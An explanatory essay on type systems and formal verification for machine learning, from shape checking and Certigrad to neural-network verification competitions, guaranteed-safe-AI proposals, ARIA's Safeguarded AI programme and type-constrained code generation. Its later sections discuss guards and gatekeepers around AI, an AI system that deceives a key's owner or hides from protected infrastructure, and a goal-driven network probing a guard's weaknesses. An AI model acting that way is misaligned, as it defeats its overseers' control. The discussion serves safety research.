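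Faults specific to deep learning are also a small part of what developers of these systems fix. When Humbatova and colleagues first sampled 100 reports and fixes from machine-learning projects, 97 were unrelated to the use of a deep-learning library, and most of those concerned ordinary programming bugs. The taxonomy leaves such bugs out. Ordinary static typing might catch about 15% of them, as it did in JavaScript, but that figure may not carry over to Python.

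### A shape error, caught at three different times

Suppose a program classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the program handles 32 images at a time, so its input is an array of 32 rows and 784 columns. To get a score for each of the ten digits, it multiplies this array by an array of weights, which should be 784 by 10, but the programmer mistypes the size as 748 by 10.

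One array can be multiplied by another only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. Here the first has 784 columns and the second has 748 rows, so they can't be multiplied.

In plain Python, the program stops with an error when it reaches the multiplication. That takes a few seconds if the multiplication is in the first step of training, but it may take a day of training if the program uses the faulty weights only in a final evaluation.

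A run-time shape checker such as jaxtyping, a Python library that works with several array libraries, lets the programmer declare how the shapes must fit together:

```
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def scores(images:  Float[Array, "batch pixels"],
           weights: Float[Array, "pixels classes"]
          ) -> Float[Array, "batch classes"]:
    return images @ weights
```

When the program calls this function, the checker reads the first array and records that "batch" is 32 and "pixels" is 784. It then finds that "pixels" is 748 in the second array and reports the mismatch before the multiplication. The error still appears only when the program runs, but the message points to the function call, and the checker also catches wrong shapes that would not have stopped the program.

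With static shape types, multiplication itself has a type:

multiply : Matrix m n → Matrix n p → Matrix m p

The checker matches Matrix 32 784 with the first argument, which gives n = 784. The second argument requires n = 748. No value of n satisfies both, so the checker rejects the program before it loads any images.

Hasktorch, which makes the PyTorch machine-learning library available in Haskell, offers types of this sort. They can also record an array's numerical type and the processor that holds it, which would expose some of the graphics-processor faults in the table. Dex, a research language from Google, gives each dimension its own index type. A programmer can declare one index type for pixels and another for digits, and the checker rejects code that uses a digit to look up a pixel. This works even if the two dimensions have the same size, in which case comparing sizes would not reveal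 the mistake.

Since version 3.11, Python's own type annotations have been able to describe arrays with any number of dimensions, but they have no standard way to do arithmetic on the dimension sizes. In the jaxtyping example, an ordinary static checker checks only that each argument is an array.

### Shapes known only at run time

A type with a variable in it solves the simplest version of this problem. If the number of images isn't a multiple of 32, the last batch is smaller, but the program still type-checks because the type of "multiply" holds for any batch size m.

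Filtering is harder to check. Suppose the program removes every image that is too blurred. The checker can represent the number of remaining images only as an unknown, k. If the program filters the labels separately, the number of remaining labels is another unknown, j. The programmer may know that j must equal k because both steps used the same list of blurred images, but the checker treats the two numbers as unrelated, so it rejects any operation that needs one label per image.

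The programmer can compare the two sizes at run time and stop the program if they differ. With dependent types, a successful comparison produces a proof that j = k, which the checker accepts in all the code that follows, so one run-time check replaces many. Alternatively, the programmer can filter images and labels together as pairs, which leaves only one unknown size.

Arithmetic on array sizes can also be hard for a type checker. Sliding a 5 by 5 filter over a 28 by 28 image gives a 24 by 24 result, because 28 − 5 + 1 = 24, and flattening that result gives a row of 576 numbers. A checker can verify this easily when it knows the sizes. If the image is n by n, the row has (n − 4)² numbers. That expression isn't linear in n, so it falls outside the simple logic that Jhala and Vazou use to keep refinement checking automatic. The programmer then has to supply a proof, check at run time or give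 up some precision.

### Types for what the data mean

A type that records only an array's shape does not distinguish 784 pixel values from 784 house prices. In *What's in a (Data) Type?*, Moher, Gruninger and Sanner propose a framework called MeTS (meaningful type safety), in which types also record what the data refer to. They demonstrate it on the Canadian census with a prototype in Idris, a language with dependent types.

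In MeTS, a population is a number with a place, a time and a history of the operations that produced it. To add up populations, a program must supply a list together with a proof that the list satisfies three conditions:

- No region in the list overlaps another.
- All the figures are from the same time.
- All the figures are measured counts, not estimates or averages.

One of their examples is Campbellton, which lies partly in New Brunswick and partly in Quebec. A program that adds the whole town's population to the populations of its two parts counts everyone twice. All three figures are whole numbers of people, so an ordinary type checker accepts the sum. MeTS rejects it because the list fails the first condition.

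The conditions are a specification and can be wrong. MeTS treats two regions as separate if neither is part of the other. Under this definition, a school district and a health district that share half their residents are separate, so a program could add their populations and count the shared residents twice. The error matters less for census regions that nest inside one another.

The conditions can also be too strict. MeTS forbids averages of averages, which are often misleading. Moher and colleagues give the example of averaging the average for Toronto and Hamilton with the average for Guelph and Kitchener. But both groups have two cities, so the result equals the average for all four.

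The same approach could catch some leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training data and makes a model look better than it is. Moher and colleagues mention a model trained on observations later than those in its test set. A type for the two sets could require a proof that every training date comes before every test date. A history of operations could reveal another common mistake, rescaling all the data using their overall average before splitting them. But types could not detect that the same patient appears in both sets under two different names.

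In the prototype, the facts about regions are part of the program, so Idris can check them before it runs. A real data set is usually loaded from a file while the program is running, so the program would have to test the conditions then, as with unknown shapes. MeTS remains a proof of concept. Moher and colleagues checked that it rejected their examples, but did not measure how many errors it would prevent in practice.

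### Certigrad: training code with a proof

Types that describe data don't show that a training program calculates the right thing. The central calculation is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights alters the loss fastest. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its gradient code correct.

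They introduce the method with the function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its gradient is 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean works out the true gradient from the standard rules and leaves the programmer to prove that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation is false for almost every x, so the proof fails, and the right-hand side is what the program should have computed. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both sides equal one half there. At x = 2 they are about 0.12 and 0.88.

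Certigrad handles networks that make random choices as they run. Calculating the exact gradient of such a network is usually impractical, so the program estimates it from random samples. Selsam and colleagues proved that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true gradient:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the network's calculation, θ its weights, X the values that occur in one random run, and "bprop" the program that estimates the gradient. E is the average over all random runs, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

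The theorem requires that the network be well formed, that the necessary gradients and integrals exist, and that the order of differentiation and integration can be swapped. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of these preconditions only when the proof failed without them. They also wrote a program that proves the preconditions for particular models, and used it on the model they trained.

The proof also exposed mistakes in the code. To make the program faster, they wrote a version that stores intermediate results and tried to prove it equivalent to the slower one. The attempt revealed two errors in the code, even though it was short and simple.

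Three assumptions lie outside the proof:

- **The mathematics.** Selsam and colleagues assumed the basic facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals. A single false assumption can ruin everything. For instance, if x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, then one can prove that 0 = 1.
- **The arithmetic.** The proof is about real numbers with unlimited precision, while the program uses rounded ones. SHOLIS had rounding faults that its proofs missed for a similar reason.
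- **The matrix library.** Certigrad uses Eigen, an ordinary library written in C++, for its array operations. The proof holds for the running program only if Eigen does what the proof says those operations do.

Selsam and colleagues trained the same model on images of handwritten digits twice, once with Certigrad and once with Google's TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. This shows that proved code like Certigrad's can be fast enough to use, at least for a small model on two processor cores. It doesn't show that proof made the results more reliable, because TensorFlow trained the model just as well.

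*TorchLean* (2026) extends the idea using the current version of Lean. Programmers can write layers, loss functions and whole training loops in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean translates supported programs into a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning. Lean now has a large library of proved mathematics, whereas Selsam and colleagues had to develop their own.

One aim of *TorchLean* is to ensure that a proof about a trained network applies to the network people run. A certificate for a version with a different padding rule or order of dimensions may be valid without applying to the one in use. The framework therefore checks results from outside tools against its own graph before accepting them.

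### Programs that run and learn worse

Most of the shape errors above stop the program, but some don't, because Python's array libraries stretch arrays to make them fit. Suppose a program predicts two values, and the correct answers are 0 and 10. The predictions are in an array of two rows and one column, and the answers are in a plain list of two. When the program subtracts one set from the other, the library pairs every prediction with every answer and returns a 2 by 2 array without reporting an error.

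If the predictions are perfect, the differences are 0, −10, 10 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 50. If the program predicts 5 both times, every difference is 5 or −5, and the mean of the squares is 25. The useless prediction has the lower loss, so the loss falls during training as the network learns to give the average answer to every question.

A type could catch this fault, but only if it forbids the stretching. If the type of subtraction follows the library's rule, the 2 by 2 result is legal, and the function that takes the mean accepts an array of any shape, so neither step reports an error. The programmer has to declare that the loss function needs two lists of the same length, and a run-time checker would then reject the first call. This fault is a better argument for shape types than the 748 by 10 array, which Python would have rejected anyway.

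One developer whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem. His program loaded images with the colour channel as the first dimension when it should have been the last. The program still ran, and he never understood how. Types that name each dimension would expose such a mismatch, as long as the image-loading code labels the dimensions correctly.

Other silent faults produce values of the right shape, so checking shapes would not catch them. Selsam and colleagues describe a programmer who derives a formula by hand and writes σ² − μ² where it should be σ² + μ². Both expressions give numbers, and they are equal when μ is zero. The only symptom is a disappointing graph, and the programmer may blame the data, the settings or the design of the network long before suspecting the algebra. An attempt to prove the formula correct would fail at the wrong sign.

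Even experts can struggle to tell such a fault from bad luck. Selsam and colleagues cite a report that one model's loss kept growing in the middle of training with Theano, a machine-learning library then almost ten years old. Theano's developers had to run experiments and compare the library with other systems before they agreed that the cause was probably a mistake in their code. They still hadn't found the mistake when Selsam and colleagues wrote their paper.

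Rushby's warning that reliability figures need a clear idea of what counts as failure applies here too. If a network recognises 92% of images and would have recognised 95% had its training code been correct, no single wrong answer is evidence of the fault, because a correctly trained network would also have made mistakes.

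## Can a trained model be proved to behave well?

Even a correct training program can produce a network that makes mistakes, so some researchers try to prove properties of the trained network itself. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is an ordinary calculation. A verifier takes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, as the refinement checker did for the dosing program. It tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or to find a counterexample. A programmer can explain why each step of a dosing program keeps the dose under its ceiling, but nobody can do that for each of a network's weights, so the verifier has to work out the intermediate conditions itself.

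### Bounds, lines and cases

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a function such as ReLU to the total z. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't settle this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value that each step could produce:

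- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
- ReLU turns negative values into 0, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1.
- Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. They allow both terms to be 1 at once, which would require each input to exceed the other.

The verifier can tighten them by splitting the region into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is zero or negative, so the second term is 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. So y is at most 1 everywhere, and the property holds.

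Another way to tighten the bounds is to track how each term depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The first term is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the second is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the best verifiers compute bounds from lines, adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds, and split any case that remains unsettled.

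Verification takes a lot of computation because of splitting. Each neuron whose total could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier avoids checking most of these cases individually because the bounds often determine a neuron's sign, or settle a whole group of cases, early on.

### Why no method is fast on every network

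In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every such network would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in a large class for which nobody knows one. One of those problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

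A network can encode the clauses, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds, so adding one such term for each clause counts the failures. Setting every variable to one half would also make every term 0, whether or not the clauses can be satisfied. To rule this out, the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which for x between 0 and 1 is 0 only at the two ends. The output can then reach 0 only when the clauses have a solution, so a verifier that could always decide whether the output stays above 0 would solve 3-SAT.

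Some researchers went further and derived exponential lower bounds on verification time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Those bounds have been unsupported since October 2026, when OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis, found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and its model Claude found the core algorithm. Katz's NP-completeness result still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily speed up verification, because translating a network into 3-SAT can produce a much larger problem.

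### From ACAS Xu to today's networks

The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but it doesn't specify which way to turn.

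Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Their first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. A deliberately basic entry that computed bounds but never split cases proved only 54, so splitting accounts for most of the proofs.

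The competition has run every year since 2020. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. Its results on six sets of problems show the range:

| Task | Parameters (mostly weights) | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
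| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising objects when the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generating road images with a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

These counts don't measure how reliable networks generally are, because the organisers want problems that separate good verifiers from bad ones. For the photographs, the proposers removed every image that a basic method could verify.

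The properties are also narrower than the task names suggest. In the camera problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a moving robot vibrates. Most of the image problems concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a particular one. Such a proof covers only that image and its neighbours, so a new photograph needs a separate proof. Robustness also does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that answered "cat" to every image would be robust.

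Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained to be easy to verify. When every colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 84% and a certified accuracy of 66%. With 8 steps, a network of the same design had 57% and 35%. A wider version of the first network had a slightly higher ordinary accuracy, 85%, but a certified accuracy of 60%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, against 7% for the narrower one, so the lower certified accuracy may reflect the time verification takes more than any weakness in the network.

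The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's largest network, VGG16, has 138 million, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's two image transformers, which have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The people who proposed them had to replace one of the usual components to make verification easier. Both classify only about 60% of images correctly.

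### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while networks compute with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add up the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such rounding errors to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it would not.

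Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount. In the two-input network above, y never exceeds 1 inside the region, but an input just outside it, x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, gives y = 1.0001. One tool could correctly prove y ≤ 1 while another got credit for "refuting" it with that input. In 2026 the organisers required every input to be exactly inside the region. An output that broke the property, however slightly, then counted as a refutation. A tool whose output came within 0.0001 of breaking it still got its points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

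Ordinary bugs in the tools can also produce false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a reported proof as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. The 1,982 proofs are therefore results that no competitor refuted. To catch false proofs, the competition includes problems with known answers, such as 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks. It also includes a set of problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof there almost certainly has a bug.

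It would be safer if each verifier produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would also help with tools whose code few people have read. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

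### Stating the property as a type

A property of a network has the same form as a refinement type. The ACAS Xu rule about an approaching aircraft could be written as

{x : Vector 5 | ahead(x) ∧ approaching(x)} → {y : Vector 5 | min(y) < y[clear]}

where y[clear] is the score for "clear of conflict". In 2020 Wen Kokke and colleagues built libraries for F\* and Liquid Haskell that let programmers give networks types like this. The type checker passed the obligation to an ordinary SMT solver, and their experiments showed that such solvers could not cope with networks of a useful size.

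Vehicle, a later language by Matthew Daggitt, Kokke and others, leaves the proof to specialised verifiers. The programmer declares the network's type and states the property once. The compiler can turn that statement into a query for a verifier, a loss function for training the network towards the property, or a lemma for a proof about the whole program.

Vehicle helps with a mistake that a verifier can't detect. Engineers state the ACAS Xu properties in feet and radians, but the networks take rescaled numbers. If someone rescales the distance wrongly, the verifier may produce a valid proof about the wrong region. Vehicle includes the conversion in the typed specification, so a person can review it and the compiler can apply it consistently.

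The competition has moved in the same direction. Its old format for properties had no standard parser and could not declare a network's type, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, which Daggitt helped design, has a formal grammar and strict types, and can express properties that compare two networks or two runs of one network. Every problem set in the 2026 main track had a version in the new format. Types make such properties easier to state correctly, but the verifier still has to prove them.

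### What would one prove about a language model?

Size is the obvious obstacle to verifying language models, which commonly have billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times more than the competition's image transformers. But even if a verifier could handle any network instantly, someone would still have to specify the property to be proved.

The competition's closest attempt concerns medical questions and questions about whether a chatbot is human. The proposers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and use a language model to turn each variation into a point in 30-dimensional space. They then draw the smallest box that contains those points. The verifier must prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right label everywhere in the box.

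That proof covers infinitely many points, but it is hard to say which sentences they correspond to. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

Classification tasks have right answers, but a chatbot's reply is free text, and whether it does harm may depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. For example, "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is reasonable advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease who hasn't mentioned it. A condition that refers only to the prompt and the reply can't distinguish these two cases.

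Some properties of text are exact, such as "the reply cites only documents on this list". If a program can decide whether one reply meets such a condition, it can check every reply before the user sees it, and nobody needs to verify the network. A proof about the model would mainly show that the check never has to reject anything. Proof would be most valuable for properties such as "harmless", which no program can check on a single reply, but nobody can define those properties exactly enough to prove them.

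### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Several researchers argue that we should aim for proofs anyway, and that the proofs should cover the model's surroundings too. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI systems only on hardware and software that requires proof of compliance with safety rules. The AI system could supply the proof itself, because we can check a proof without trusting its author. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others described a general scheme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

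For example, suppose an AI system chooses a patient's dose of a drug every six hours. The numbers are invented.

- **World model:** half of the drug in the body is gone by the time of the next dose. If aₜ is the amount in the body just after dose t, and dₜ is the size of that dose, then aₜ₊₁ = aₜ/2 + dₜ₊₁.
- **Specification:** aₜ must never exceed 1,500 mg.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks a proof that the system's doses always keep aₜ within the limit.

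If the system never gives more than 750 mg, the proof takes one line. Whenever aₜ ≤ 1500, the next amount is at most 750 + 750 = 1500. So if the patient starts within the limit, the amount stays within it forever. The proof uses only one fact about the AI system, its maximum dose.

Few real systems allow such a short proof, and for many the best available guarantee is a limit on the probability of harm. One approach is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. In the dosing example, the condition aₜ ≤ 1500 is the certificate, because each step preserves it. For more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate, then verify that network.

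This already works on a small scale. One example is the stable drone in the table, for which α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems. But Kaulen and colleagues explain that the equations for the drone's flight were replaced by a small neural network trained to approximate them, which made verification easier. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and whether a real drone would be stable depends on how closely the approximation matches it.

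### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the more ambitious proposals fail because of this gap between model and world. He said that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, so any guarantee about the physical world will cover only a rough approximation of it, and only for a short time.

Omohundro replied that we do know the laws that govern everyday life. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that particle physics and general relativity together cover everything people ordinarily experience. Even if Carroll is right, nobody can calculate from particle physics how much of a drug remains in the patient after six hours. That depends on the patient's kidneys, so someone has to measure it.

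His second argument is better. A proof need not predict the future in detail. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, whose position x obeys m·x″ = −kx. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed. The energy changes at the rate mv·v′ + kx·v, and since m·v′ = −kx, this is zero. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long we wait. So Dickson was wrong to limit guarantees to short periods. He was right that they hold only for the model, because this one fails as soon as someone pushes the weight.

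The dosing proof has the same weakness. If a patient has poor kidneys and 80% of the drug remains after six hours, instead of 50%, repeated 750 mg doses raise the amount towards 750/(1 − 0.8) = 3,750 mg, two and a half times the limit.

A more cautious world model could assume only that at most 80% remains. The maximum dose must then fall to 300 mg, because 0.8 × 1500 + 300 = 1500. The guarantee now covers both patients, but once levels stabilize, the one with healthy kidneys has at most 600 mg in the body, which may be too little to work. Guaranteed safe AI can allow for uncertainty in this way, but the AI system is allowed to do less when we know less about the world.

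In his third argument, Omohundro compares AI systems with bridges. Engineers design bridges using design rules and tables of material strengths rather than particle physics, and bridges very rarely collapse. He suggests writing those rules in Lean so that an AI system can prove that its design follows them. This seems right for bridges, and it would make an AI system's design much easier to audit. But the proof would show only that the design follows the rules. We trust the rules for bridges because engineers have spent centuries learning from collapses, and we have no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people.

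### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson also doubts that anyone can write an adequate specification of harm. A machine that makes DNA to order could require a proof that each sequence is safe. The proof is easy if "safe" means that the sequence matches nothing on a list of known dangerous ones, but a proof that the sequence can't harm anyone would have to cover everything the DNA might do in any living thing. Software has the same problem. A program can send only ordinary requests and still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and no proof can rule that out without a description of every system the program might reach.

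Omohundro answers that he wants to protect particular things, such as cryptographic keys, power networks and the hardware that runs AI systems. Designers can build these so that proofs about them are possible, and can state exactly what must not happen to them. This makes his proposal much more plausible, for the same reason that partial specifications suited medical expert systems. The owners of a key don't have to define harm in general to require that the key never leaves a device.

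It also means giving up the claim that the AI system as a whole is safe. A system that can't steal a key may still deceive the key's owner, or act through machines that don't require proofs. Omohundro agrees that an AI system that hides from protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. Dickson's objection therefore holds against a general guarantee of safety, but it does little to weaken the case for proving specific protections.

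### What became of ARIA's programme

The best-funded test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

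The programme has since changed course twice. It had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems that could produce the models and proofs. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, because he expected general AI systems to acquire most of those abilities soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* that moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

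ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that advanced AI improved faster than expected and that the assumption that high-risk systems might not become openly available was wrong. As of December 2026, the page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

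ARIA didn't say that the original plan had proved impossible, so the change is not evidence for Dickson's objections. Still, his objections apply least to the new targets. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the processor's rules, which people can describe almost exactly, and many security properties are easy to state. Work on physical systems continues in the theory part of the programme. Researchers there aim to develop models that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks, and specifications such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA expects to finish at the end of 2027.

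### Proving the guard

Quinn Dougherty, who works with the proof checker Rocq, also favours proving the parts that people can describe. An AI product contains a lot of ordinary software around the network, and he would apply every available method to that software. He thinks formal proof will be of little use for the learned parts until researchers understand much better how networks arrive at their outputs. The competition's results show that automatic methods can establish some facts about a network that nobody understands. This doesn't contradict Dougherty, because his claim is about proofs in systems such as Rocq and excludes methods that compute bounds automatically.

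If one of those ordinary parts handles the network's output before it takes effect, a proof about that part can protect people from the network's mistakes. In the dosing example, a guard could replace any dose above 750 mg with 750 mg. The proof that the patient stays within the limit then holds for every network, including a retrained one. Verifying the network itself would take far more work and would have to be repeated after each change.

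*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops this idea into a general approach. Rushby also wrote the 1988 NASA report on expert systems. The paper distinguishes between avoiding faults, tolerating them, and recovering from failures. For critical systems, engineers usually aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, mainly by avoiding faults, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands machine learning that well, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would put little trust in the network and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify in the conventional way.

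But many guards need accurate information about their surroundings. The dosing guard assumes that half of the drug disappears between doses. A better guard would measure the amount m still in the patient's body and allow a dose of at most 1500 − m. It needs no assumption about how fast the drug disappears, so it would protect patients with poor kidneys without giving everyone else too little. It relies on the measurement, for which a blood test may be accurate enough. But a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, which usually requires machine learning.

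Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce the trust placed in such a guard, including adding a second detector of a different kind. Suppose each detector misses one vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same vehicle one time in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, 1% of vehicles appear in fog, and each detector independently misses a tenth of those. Each still misses one vehicle in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same vehicle one time in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate in the first case. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest defining narrow operating conditions and assessing the detectors separately in each. The car could then be programmed not to drive in fog, which would remove all the misses in this example.

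Refusing is safe only if the system can fall back on a safe state, as a train can by stopping. A guard that blocks every dose satisfies the 1,500 mg limit, but the patient may die without the drug. To prevent this, the specification also needs a minimum dose, and when the guard blocks a dose it must do something else to get the patient treated, such as give a standard dose or call a doctor.

A guard's failure rate also depends on what the network sends it. Rushby's text editor failed more often for a hacker than for a secretary, and a network trained to achieve a goal that the guard obstructs may similarly trigger the guard's failures much more often than random testing would. This is a reason to prefer guards that need no machine learning, and to prove guards correct where possible, because a proof covers unusual inputs as well as common ones.

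How much a guard can prove about a language model depends on whether the model acts as an agent or only writes text. The guard can enforce exact rules about an agent's actions, such as which files the agent may change or how much money it may spend, but to check text, the guard has to judge what the text means. The paper that introduced the sentence problems suggests using its verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems, for example to screen users' questions. Such a filter comes with a proof for each box of paraphrases, but a question outside every box gets only the classifier's unproved judgement.

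## Does type checking improve the code that language models write?

Code is easier to check than most of what a language model writes. A type checker can determine whether a program is well typed without information about its purpose, and the result means the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The model itself doesn't guarantee well-typed code. It writes in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long, and samples each one according to its probability of coming next.

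Developers can use a type checker in two ways when a model writes code. Usually they let the model finish, run the checker, and send any error messages back to the model for another attempt. They can also use constrained decoding, which blocks each token that could not lead to a well-typed program. Researchers judge both methods by how many programs compile and how many pass tests. Passing the tests matters more, since a well-typed program can still be wrong.

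### Steering each token

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker of the second kind for TypeScript. In one of their examples, a model has written this much of a function:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function parseInt turns a string (a piece of text) into a whole number, but num is already a number. Five continuations show what a type check adds to a check of grammar:

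| Next characters | Fault | Grammar check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | The bracket is still open | Rejects | Rejects |
| `ber` | No variable is called "number" | Accepts | Rejects |
| `()` | num is not a function | Accepts | Rejects |
| `, 10)` | parseInt needs a string | Accepts | Rejects |
| `.toString()` | None | Accepts | Accepts |

An ordinary type checker is no use here, because it rejects every unfinished program. The constrained decoder needs to know whether any continuation would make the program valid. If L is the set of well-typed programs, it has to decide whether the text so far, s, belongs to

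Lᵖ = {s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}

Mündler and colleagues do this with an automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves from state to state. They designed it to have what they call the prefix property, which means that every state it can reach has a path to a complete, well-typed program. If the automaton is still in some state after reading a token, the program can be finished. Otherwise, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero and the model samples another.

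To make this work for types, each state records the position in the grammar, the variables declared so far with their types, the type that the current expression must have, and the type that the function must return. After "parseInt(", the automaton records that the argument must be a string. After "num", it records that the expression so far is a number.

It then searches for operations that turn the type at hand into the type required. The search treats types as points on a map and operations as roads between them:

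number → (take its member toString) → function returning a string → (call it) → string

Because this route exists, the decoder allows a full stop after "num" but blocks ", 10)", which would end the argument while it is still a number. CodeLlama 34B wrote ", 10)" without the constraints and ".toString()" with them.

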